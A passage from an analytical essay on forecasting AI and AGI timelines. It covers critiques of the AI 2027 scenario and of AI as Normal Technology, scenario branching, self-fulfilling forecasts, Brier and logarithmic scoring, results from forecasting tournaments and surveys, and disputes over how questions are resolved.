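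The first hope is harder to defend as forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that a causal story will make a short timeline feel more plausible whether or not it is probable. This effect still has some value if readers had never considered the possibility, but the story gives them no basis for deciding how much to change their estimates.

The team did not think the scenario was likely to happen on schedule. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggests treating the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means he saw about a four in five chance that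 AI would progress more slowly.

Little of this is prominent in *AI 2027* itself, which is one of the main complaints of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of predictions of imminent AGI. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus notes that only one of the three forecasts in the scenario's own appendix gave superhuman coding even a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027. He also objects that the scenario doesn't seriously analyze alternatives or give probabilities for them. Its two endings only partly answer this objection, because they diverge after AI has surpassed human researchers, and the scenario shows only one path to that point.

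Marcus also explains how the writing hides gaps in the argument. The scenario gives few details of how anyone built Agent-3, the third in a series of fictional AI systems, before moving to what the president hears about it in a briefing. A reader following the politics may stop asking whether the system could exist. This criticism is persuasive, and it suggests a useful way to test a scenario, by removing the characters and checking how much evidence remains for each technical step.

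Marcus's own estimate is less persuasive. To show how unlikely the scenario is, he assumes it requires eight independent steps with a 5 percent chance each, and multiplies them to get about 4 in 100 billion. He calls the 5 percent generous and says he assumed independence for simplicity. But the steps are far from independent, since in the story each AI system helps to build the next. If the first step had a 5 percent chance and each of the other seven had a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be about 0.04 percent, which is ten million times higher.

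That is still a tiny probability, and Marcus is right that the story will almost certainly not happen exactly as written. But the danger it describes could remain even if most of the details are wrong. His better argument is that a delay in one step delays all the later ones. That implies longer timelines, whereas the multiplication seems to imply that nothing like the scenario will ever happen.

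Press reports later compared the 2027 of the title with the forecasters' newer medians and reported the difference as a delay. This compares a mode with a median. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's mode was 2027 and his median was 2028. In the later figures that Ord discusses, for AI that matches top human experts, his mode is 2028 and his median 2030. Going from the old mode to the new median suggests a delay of three years, but his mode moved by one year and his median by two, and part of that change may come from the slightly different milestones. The forecasters bear some responsibility for the confusion because they put the mode in the title.

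### *AI as Normal Technology*

A story of slow change can seem just as inevitable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They say that developers must first turn new methods into useful products, that people and organisations must then change how they work, and that caution and regulation slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous.

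This prediction also combines several claims: that general advances in AI need a lot of further work before they are useful in each industry, that organisations adapt slowly, that society keeps insisting on caution, and that AI does not greatly speed up any of these processes. If each claim has an 85 percent chance of being true given the others before it, there is a 52 percent chance that all four are true. Like AGI, slow change could also come about in other ways, for example if AI research stalled, so the probability of slow change should be higher than the probability that this explanation is correct.

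The history of electricity makes the argument more vivid and, unlike a fictional AI system, is real evidence. But readers see only the outcome that occurred, so the delay can look more inevitable than it did at the time. Electricity is also only one case in the reference class, and someone who reasoned instead from ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months, would expect a much faster pace. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that trying a chatbot is different from reorganising a factory.

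"AI as Normal Technology" explicitly rejects technological determinism. It presents "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its future and a recommendation for how to treat it. The prediction and the recommendation are hard to separate afterwards, because if governments follow the recommendation and AI spreads slowly, observers may not know whether the prediction was right or the policy worked.

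*AI 2027* gives dates, so it is easier to prove wrong than Narayanan and Kapoor's account of a process that takes decades, which can remain plausible through many years of surprising news. The finding that Anthropic is improving its models faster does not refute their argument, which is mainly about what happens outside the laboratory. Fully automated companies outcompeting ordinary ones within a few years would count heavily against it. Anyone who finds their account convincing should decide in advance what less dramatic event would change their mind.

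### Safeguards against a single story

A forecaster can keep a scenario's advantages if she treats it as one branch among several. In this invented example, she estimates the chance of AGI by the end of 2035:

| Branch | Chance of the branch | Chance of AGI by 2035 in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over most AI research by 2030, and nobody slows it down | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| AI takes over most AI research by 2030, and governments slow it down | 10% | 50% | 5% |
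| AI improves steadily but people still do most of the research | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| Progress stalls | 15% | 5% | 0.8% |
| Something not on this list | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 46% |

The first branch makes the best story and contributes about half of the total, but it has only a one in four chance. Because the probabilities of the five branches must add up to 100 percent, she can't raise one without lowering another. This guards against what seems to have happened in the Canadian exercise, where picturing each possibility made it seem more likely.

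The third column contains conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming something else happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend these because policymakers have often ignored forecasts that did not show how their decisions would affect the outcome. In the example, if AI has taken over research, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 90 percent without a slowdown and 50 percent with one. An official can use that comparison, while the overall figure of 46 percent gives her little guidance. She would need to check that the slowdown causes the gap, since governments might be more likely to intervene in worlds that differ in other ways.

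The last branch covers shocks that nobody has thought of. No formula gives its probability, but a forecaster can count how often something outside the list decided the outcome of earlier predictions. Shocks may bring AGI forward as well as delay it, so she should not assume that this branch contains only late dates.

Some evidence suggests that training in these habits improves forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a training module lasting less than an hour during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. The training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent compared with a control group. Earlier training materials for the tournaments had taught people to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees, and had warned against predicting too much change or giving mutually exclusive outcomes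 probabilities that add up to more than one. Because the training combined several techniques, the results do not show which of them worked. The questions were also about geopolitics, over much shorter periods than most AGI forecasts cover.

Another easy check is to ask about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman found that people make the conjunction error much less often when they think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities. A forecaster can ask in how many of 100 possible futures AI takes over most AI research by 2030, and in how many of those futures governments slow it down. The second number clearly can't be larger than the first.

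A forecaster can also imagine that her forecast has failed and write down why, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 would suppose that it is 2031 and AGI has not arrived, then explain what went wrong with the forecast. The closest experimental support comes from *Reasons for Confidence*, a 1980 study by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, in which people were less overconfident about their answers to general-knowledge questions after listing reasons they might be wrong. Predicting AGI is a quite different task from answering such questions. A vivid story of failure can also mislead, just as a vivid story of success can, so anyone who expects slow progress should do the exercise too and explain why AGI arrived early.

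Finally, a forecaster can name in advance the signs that would change her mind. If she learned that AI had taken over most AI research by 2030, only the first two branches in the table above would remain, and her probability of AGI by 2035 would rise to 79 percent. If she learned that it had not, the other three would remain, and her probability would fall to 29 percent. Writing down both numbers beforehand will make it harder for her to explain away either result.

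The sign has to be clear enough to recognise. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners reconsider longer timelines if AI "substantially" automates more than 50 percent of AI research. By Anthropic's index, AI did at least large parts of more than 90 percent of the company's research work in August 2026, but led only 26 percent. Planners could conclude that Anthropic had far exceeded the threshold or that it was only about halfway there. The other trigger Sarma and colleagues propose, AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, is easier to check but still needs a specified success rate. GPT-6 Astra, for example, completes week-long tasks only about half the time.

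A scenario can be worth preparing for even if it is unlikely. As Sarma and colleagues point out, military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the consequences would be so serious. A government could reasonably prepare for the scenario in *AI 2027* in the same way. But the amount of planning is not evidence that the event is likely.

### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

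A forecast about AI can affect investors, companies and governments, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. Moore's law is the classic example from technology. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. The industry later built its plans around the expected pace. A chip company that expected its rivals to keep to that pace had to match them, and its suppliers knew roughly when to have the next generation of equipment ready.

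Nobody can rerun history without the prediction to see how much it contributed. Expectations could not have kept the trend going if the physics had not allowed it. But once companies used the forecast as a target, its continued accuracy was no longer independent evidence that progress would have happened at that rate without it.

A forecaster can include this influence in her estimate. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving by a certain date if nobody expects it, and every 10 points of published probability attract enough investment to add 5 points to that chance. If she publishes 20 percent, the true chance becomes 30 percent and her forecast is too low. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 40 percent, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40.

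Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose a catastrophe has a 40 percent chance if nobody responds, and every 10 percentage points in the published forecast prompt precautions that lower the chance by 3 points. Publishing 40 percent then lowers the chance to 28 percent, while a forecast of about 31 percent would still be correct after people responded to it. When no catastrophe follows, critics may call the warning a false alarm even if it helped prevent the catastrophe.

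Sometimes more than one forecast would be correct if widely believed. Suppose companies race to build AGI only if they believe it is more than 25 percent likely by a given date, and that its chance of arriving by then is 40 percent if they race and 10 percent if they don't. A forecast of 40 percent would be correct if the companies believed it, and so would a forecast of 10 percent. A story that makes a race seem inevitable could therefore help cause one.

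Marcus's most serious charge against *AI 2027* is that it is speeding up the AI race, though he accepts that it was meant to slow it. In his view, stories of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money, and a plot built on conflict between the United States and China encourages hawks in both countries. The scenario did reach people in power, since Vice President JD Vance said he had read it. But Marcus doesn't measure its effect on funding or policy, and it might also have persuaded some readers to support restrictions, so its overall effect could have been to speed up the race or to slow it.

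In 2026 some of the pressure to slow down came from within the industry. In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate. His third proposal, to let in outside evaluators, was the only one he committed Anthropic to carrying out on its own. Such calls do not mean that development has slowed, and the competitive pressure that AI company employees described in their statement makes it hard for any one company to act alone.

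Forecasters who extend a trend usually assume that nobody will deliberately slow development. If time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months, as they have recently, they would reach 2,000 hours, or a year of one person's work, around May 2028. An agreement that halved the rate of progress throughout 2027 would delay that date by six months, to about November 2028. If the slower rate began in January 2027 and continued indefinitely, the date would be around autumn 2029. Even a lasting agreement would therefore delay the date by less than a year and a half, which is about as much as some of the problems in measuring time horizons change it.

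Calls for a slowdown from people inside AI companies may also be evidence about how fast AI is improving, because these people are more likely to ask for a slowdown if they see rapid progress. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2032 without a slowdown and 20 percent with one, and thinks a slowdown is 10 percent likely. Her overall estimate is 47 percent. After the calls, she raises the chance of a slowdown to 25 percent and the chance of AGI without one to 55 percent. Her overall estimate is now 46 percent. Someone who saw only the two totals would miss that she now expects faster progress in the absence of a slowdown and also thinks a slowdown is more likely.

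## Scoring forecasts when few outcomes are known

To compare forecasts across many people and questions, researchers use scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Statisticians have long known how to design rules that reward forecasters for stating the probabilities they believe. The harder problem in AI forecasting is that there are few outcomes to score. A forecast that gives AGI a 47 percent chance by 2032, for example, can't be scored until AGI arrives or the deadline passes.

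### Brier and logarithmic scores

For a single forecast, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster says 30 percent, she scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 when the event does not happen and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 when it does. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened, so she scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 when the event does not happen and ln 0.3 = −1.20 when it does. Better forecasts get lower Brier scores but higher logarithmic scores.

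Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by stating what she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is q but says p. Her average Brier score, by her own estimate, will be

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Her average logarithmic score will be q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above it, so this score is also best at p = q.

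Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, with lower scores better, someone who believed an event had a 30 percent chance would average 0.42 by saying 30 percent and 0.30 by saying zero, so she would gain by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the difference, so the same two answers average 0.21 and 0.30, and she does better by reporting what she believes.

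The two proper scores, Brier and logarithmic, differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10 percent. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −2.3, and a forecast of zero would score minus infinity. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is also the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so it measures how far the outcome should shift a reader's trust from one to the other.

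A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their average score. In a contest with a single prize, someone who agrees with the crowd is unlikely to finish first by submitting the crowd's forecast, and may have a better chance of winning by giving extreme forecasts and getting lucky. The Metaculus Cup reduces this incentive to exaggerate by dividing its prize money in proportion to points, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

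### How little one outcome reveals

Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10 percent chance and forecaster B gives it 40 percent. If the event does not happen, A had given 90 percent to the actual outcome and B had given 60, so the result favours A by 1.5 to 1. A reader who began with equal trust in both would then be 60 percent confident that A is the better forecaster. If the event does happen, the result favours B by 4 to 1, and the same reader would be 80 percent confident that B is better.

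If ten independent questions of this kind were resolved and the event happened in none of them, the evidence would favour A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. On average, it takes about 13 such questions for the evidence to favour A by 20 to 1 if her probabilities are correct, and about 10 for it to favour B by the same ratio if B's are correct.

Questions about AI are rarely independent, because many of them depend on how fast the same few models improve. Suppose the year will be either fast or slow. Each of ten events has an 80 percent chance in a fast year and a 5 percent chance in a slow one. A thinks there is a 1 in 15 chance of a fast year, and B thinks there is a 7 in 15 chance, which gives the same 10 and 40 percent forecasts as before. If none of the ten events happens, the year was almost certainly slow. A gave a slow year a probability of 14/15 and B gave it 8/15, so the evidence favours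 A by only 1.75 to 1. The ten questions together provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

Even a long list of questions on varied subjects can fail to separate two good forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots over a season. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In four seasons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the professionals had led by 9 to 20 points, and the 9-point lead was not statistically significant. By spring 2026, their lead had fallen to 1.25 points.

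### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people around the start of 2025 to forecast the end of that year. It got 421 replies, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so this was a group that expected fast progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

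| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
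| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 20 points too low on Cybench, and about half the true figure for revenue. Many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on Cybench, which tests hacking. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for revenue, but this explains only part of the error. Many seemed to expect revenue to triple at most, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, still below the true figure.

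The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still submitting forecasts, and the best score jumped from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterward, so pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

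Some respondents also gave 80 percent intervals. The share that contained the outcome averaged 77 percent over the seven questions, close to the 80 percent that good calibration would produce, and ranged from 58 percent for revenue to 87 percent for SWE-bench Verified. But all the intervals for a given question, such as the 111 for revenue, were about the same outcome, so the survey provides only seven tests of calibration, and several of those depended on the same models.

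Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Without the 30 percent forecast, it would have been 0.14. With so few questions, one surprising outcome can determine whether a group appears skilled.

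### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more elaborate design from June to October 2022. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages, and that the incentives rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

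By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, as Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
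| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four results were not independent, since all four came from the unexpectedly rapid improvement of language models. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent gives 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, while treating the results as a single surprise gives a ratio nearer 3 to 1. The right figure is somewhere between, probably towards the lower end.

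Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and the experts' error was larger. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. The experts' better results on AI could therefore reflect either knowledge of AI or a tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field, and four related outcomes aren't enough to tell which.

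Forecasts also need to be compared with a baseline. The typical participant did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

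### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, along with members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed.

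The experts were too pessimistic, though by less than the dates suggest. A reader pointed out in a comment that the test had only 15 problems, so the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. If each problem were a matter of chance, a score of 5 out of 15 would have a standard error of 12 percentage points. The question also resolves on the best score, which favors lucky results.

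In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon, which was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra has since reached a 50 percent horizon of about a working week. If its 80 percent horizon is four to six times shorter, as METR found for earlier models, it is roughly 7 to 10 hours. The median expert had expected 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks, but it again suggests that the forecasts were too low, though this time the superforecasters were closer than the experts.

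An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which Sarma and colleagues describe, also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress between 2021 and 2023. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were better calibrated. Both his experiment and the 2022 tournament included the MATH benchmark, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

### Grading *AI 2027* as a pace

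A scenario gives no probabilities, so neither the Brier nor the logarithmic score applies to it. AI Futures Project instead graded its *AI 2027* scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. On this scale, 1 means that a prediction came true on schedule and 0.5 means that progress was half as fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 0.65.

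That figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged its 15 numerical predictions by category first. Averaging them one by one gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The results differ because seven of the 15 concern computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The group preferred the category average because computing power is a weaker indicator of how capable AI is. This is reasonable, but another grader could have defended 75 or 84 percent. In the scenario, AI begins to take over research at the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, until late 2027. At 84 percent, it would take 25 months, until around May 2027.

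The score for a single prediction depended just as much on which version of the forecast was used. Measured growth in the 80 percent time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken curve the group had published.

The lowest grade, 17 percent, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts first read this to mean that the speed-up was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. In comments there, Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the grade was so low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of where the speed-up stood when they wrote the scenario. (They did not explain it in quite the same way. Lifland called the pace "17% slower" than predicted, while Kokotajlo said that progress had kept roughly the expected slope.)

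Suppose a scenario starts with AI speeding up research 1.3-fold and predicts a 1.6-fold speed-up a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 1.05 and 1.35. The speed-up has risen by the predicted 0.3. But on the scenario's scale, 1.35 is only a sixth of the way from 1.3 to 1.6, so progress is scored at 17 percent of the predicted pace.

It is also unclear what we can conclude about the forecasters from a pace below 1. Alexander had put about 80 percent probability on AI progressing more slowly than the scenario, so he already considered that result likely. The 2025 predictions cover the ordinary part of the story. As one commenter on Second Thoughts objected, steady progress on benchmarks until early 2027 does not imply the sudden leap that the scenario describes next. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly could have made many of the same predictions for 2025.

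The group has since revised its forecasts several times, and its timelines lengthened during 2025. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. They now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the forecasts were slightly earlier again, and the group had added ways of estimating the date from revenue and from how much AI speeds up coding.

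The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, the earliest forecast was Kokotajlo's, which gave such AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

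In November the group cited the speed-up, which had been the scenario's worst result in February, as its reason for saying that reality was ahead. Progress did accelerate in between, but much of the change comes from different estimates of a quantity that nobody observes directly. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI has sped progress up only about 1.2-fold, not the 1.7-fold behind the five-month claim. The group wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below half and worries that some people are overreacting.

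### Who chooses the questions

Forecasters who choose their own questions can make their record look better or worse without changing their skill. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent if partial hits count as half. For the ten predictions made in 2025, the rates are 20 and 45 percent, a wider gap because five were partial hits.

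Most of the predictions were about fairly unlikely events, so a coin flip is the wrong baseline for these figures. Someone who predicted only that nothing unusual would happen could score far higher and tell readers nothing. The predictions also had no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell a confident miss from a long shot. They can still regrade the doubtful cases, because every verdict was published with a reason. The 2023 report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model, which was a miss after one year but came true later. A scoring rule applied to a full timeline would have given that prediction some credit.

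A similar dispute arose over a claim that Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were hardly better than chance. Metaculus analyzed all its AI forecasts and found that they clearly beat simple baselines. It argued that the criticism depended on a small subset of the questions. Metaculus had an interest in this answer, but a sample that includes every AI question it had asked is harder to rig than a selection.

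Questions that are easy to settle tend to be about numbers, such as benchmark scores and revenue. Claims about how governments will respond or whether AI systems will remain under control may matter more to a forecaster's worldview, but scorecards rarely include them because graders struggle to agree on them.

### Faulty outcomes and disputed rulings

A forecast can be right about AI and still score badly because the test was faulty. The median AI Digest forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88 percent, which was seven points too high. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems were flawed, so it doubted that the flaws had held scores down. But OpenAI's audit later found faulty tests affecting at least about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that always wrote correct code, without having seen the answers, might have scored no more than 84 percent, so the respondents may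 have overestimated the quality of the test more than the ability of the models.

Outcomes can also change after forecasts are scored. Epoch AI first gave the 2025 result on OSWorld as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which raised the median forecast's error from about 6 points to about 13. OSWorld's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so the forecasts and the result were for different tests. The survey's question about OpenAI's rating for persuasion never resolved, because OpenAI removed the category.

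A forecast's score sometimes depends more on the question's resolution rules than on the technology. The institute's panel forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland tells Reynolds that he gave this a 2 percent chance by 2027 and a 40 percent chance by 2030. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires two years to pass after publication. A forecaster who correctly predicted an AI proof in 2026 but had not read the rules would score badly on the 2027 question. Mayland, who also works on the panel's research, warns that if a question is badly defined, 100 people may be forecasting 100 different questions.

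This problem is worst for AGI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. Either result will partly measure how well they predicted what Bostrom would say.

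The newer panel lets its own members decide the outcome. They forecast whether most of them will agree that AGI exists, meaning a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. A majority vote depends less on one person's opinion, but members must forecast one another's judgements. After readers of *Introducing LEAP* found an error in the framing of a different question of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report.

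A ruling on whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI could depend on the judge. Its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, using software suited to it, might persuade someone who defines AGI as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. But it completes week-long software tasks only about half the time, so it is hard to argue that it meets the panel's demanding definition. In the Cybernews poll, 22 percent of researchers said that AGI already exists, so a majority vote among them would have rejected that claim.

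Suppose a forecaster had given AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Her logarithmic score would be −0.05 if the judge ruled that Astra does not count and −3.0 if the judge ruled that it does, even though Astra is the same system in both cases. To score well, she has to forecast the ruling. If she thinks the judge would rule incorrectly 10 percent of the time, whether or not AGI had arrived, she should answer 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 14 percent. Of those 14 percentage points, 9.5 come from the chance that the judge declares AGI when it has not arrived.

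### Whether short-range accuracy carries over

Most decisions about AGI depend on forecasts many years ahead, so a record on one-year questions is useful only if the skill carries over to longer ones. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts looking at least ten years ahead, but learned little from them about whether people can forecast that far. Many were too vague to judge, few included the forecaster's level of confidence, and there was usually no simple baseline to show whether the question had been hard.

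Some skill does persist over shorter periods. Hindustan Times reports that a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But that horizon is still under a year, and the questions did not involve a technology that might transform the conditions people were forecasting in.

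The direct evidence on AI is discouraging because accurate short-range forecasters disagree about the long term, so picking the best of them does not yield one long-range view. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about the same on the research benchmarks as those who expected it later. One reason for the disagreement is that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean for real work. These results don't show that short-range accuracy is irrelevant to long-range forecasting.

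AI forecasters offer another test of whether skill carries over to a different type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, though they may have improved since. Their record on longer-term questions is also thin. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, most of the resolved questions in ForecastBench, which compares people and AI systems, cover short periods. This limit is real, though Good Judgment has a reason to stress it because it employs superforecasters.

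This matters for the dispute about whether to defer to superforecasters on AI. Critics say that superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitics, have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and in many cases know little about the technical arguments. Defenders reply that the arrival and effects of AGI also depend on regulation, business and politics, and that nobody has a proven record across all of these. They accept that the benchmark results count against superforecasters but question how much.

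As a rough calculation, suppose a reader is 70 percent confident that superforecasters are a better guide to AGI than AI experts are, and then learns how both groups did on the tournament's four AI questions. If she is sure that skill on benchmarks carries over to AGI, and treats the four results as one surprise with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor, her confidence falls to 44 percent. If she thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that the skill carries over, it falls to 0.3 × 44 + 0.7 × 70, or 62 percent. With that same 30 percent chance, it falls only to 50 percent even if she counts the four results as independent, which raises the ratio to 65 to 1.

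Critics are right that superforecasters have not earned special deference on AI. Superforecasters' poor record on benchmarks is a good reason to trust them less about next year's scores. It is a much weaker reason to adopt the experts' AGI dates, particularly since the experts also underestimated AI and have sometimes been less accurate than the superforecasters. A better guide is whose arguments explain specific surprises, such as revenue growing faster than even optimistic respondents expected.

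Questions with intermediate deadlines could reduce the uncertainty about whether short-term accuracy carries over to longer-term forecasts. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. More of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Those results will show whether the forecasters who were accurate by 2025 were also accurate over the longer period, but by then people will already have made many of the decisions about AI that depend on these forecasts.

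## Judging forecasts before the event

Before anyone knows when AGI will arrive, readers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, how they compare with those of other skilled people, what near-term news would change them, and whether she revises them sensibly.

### Coherence

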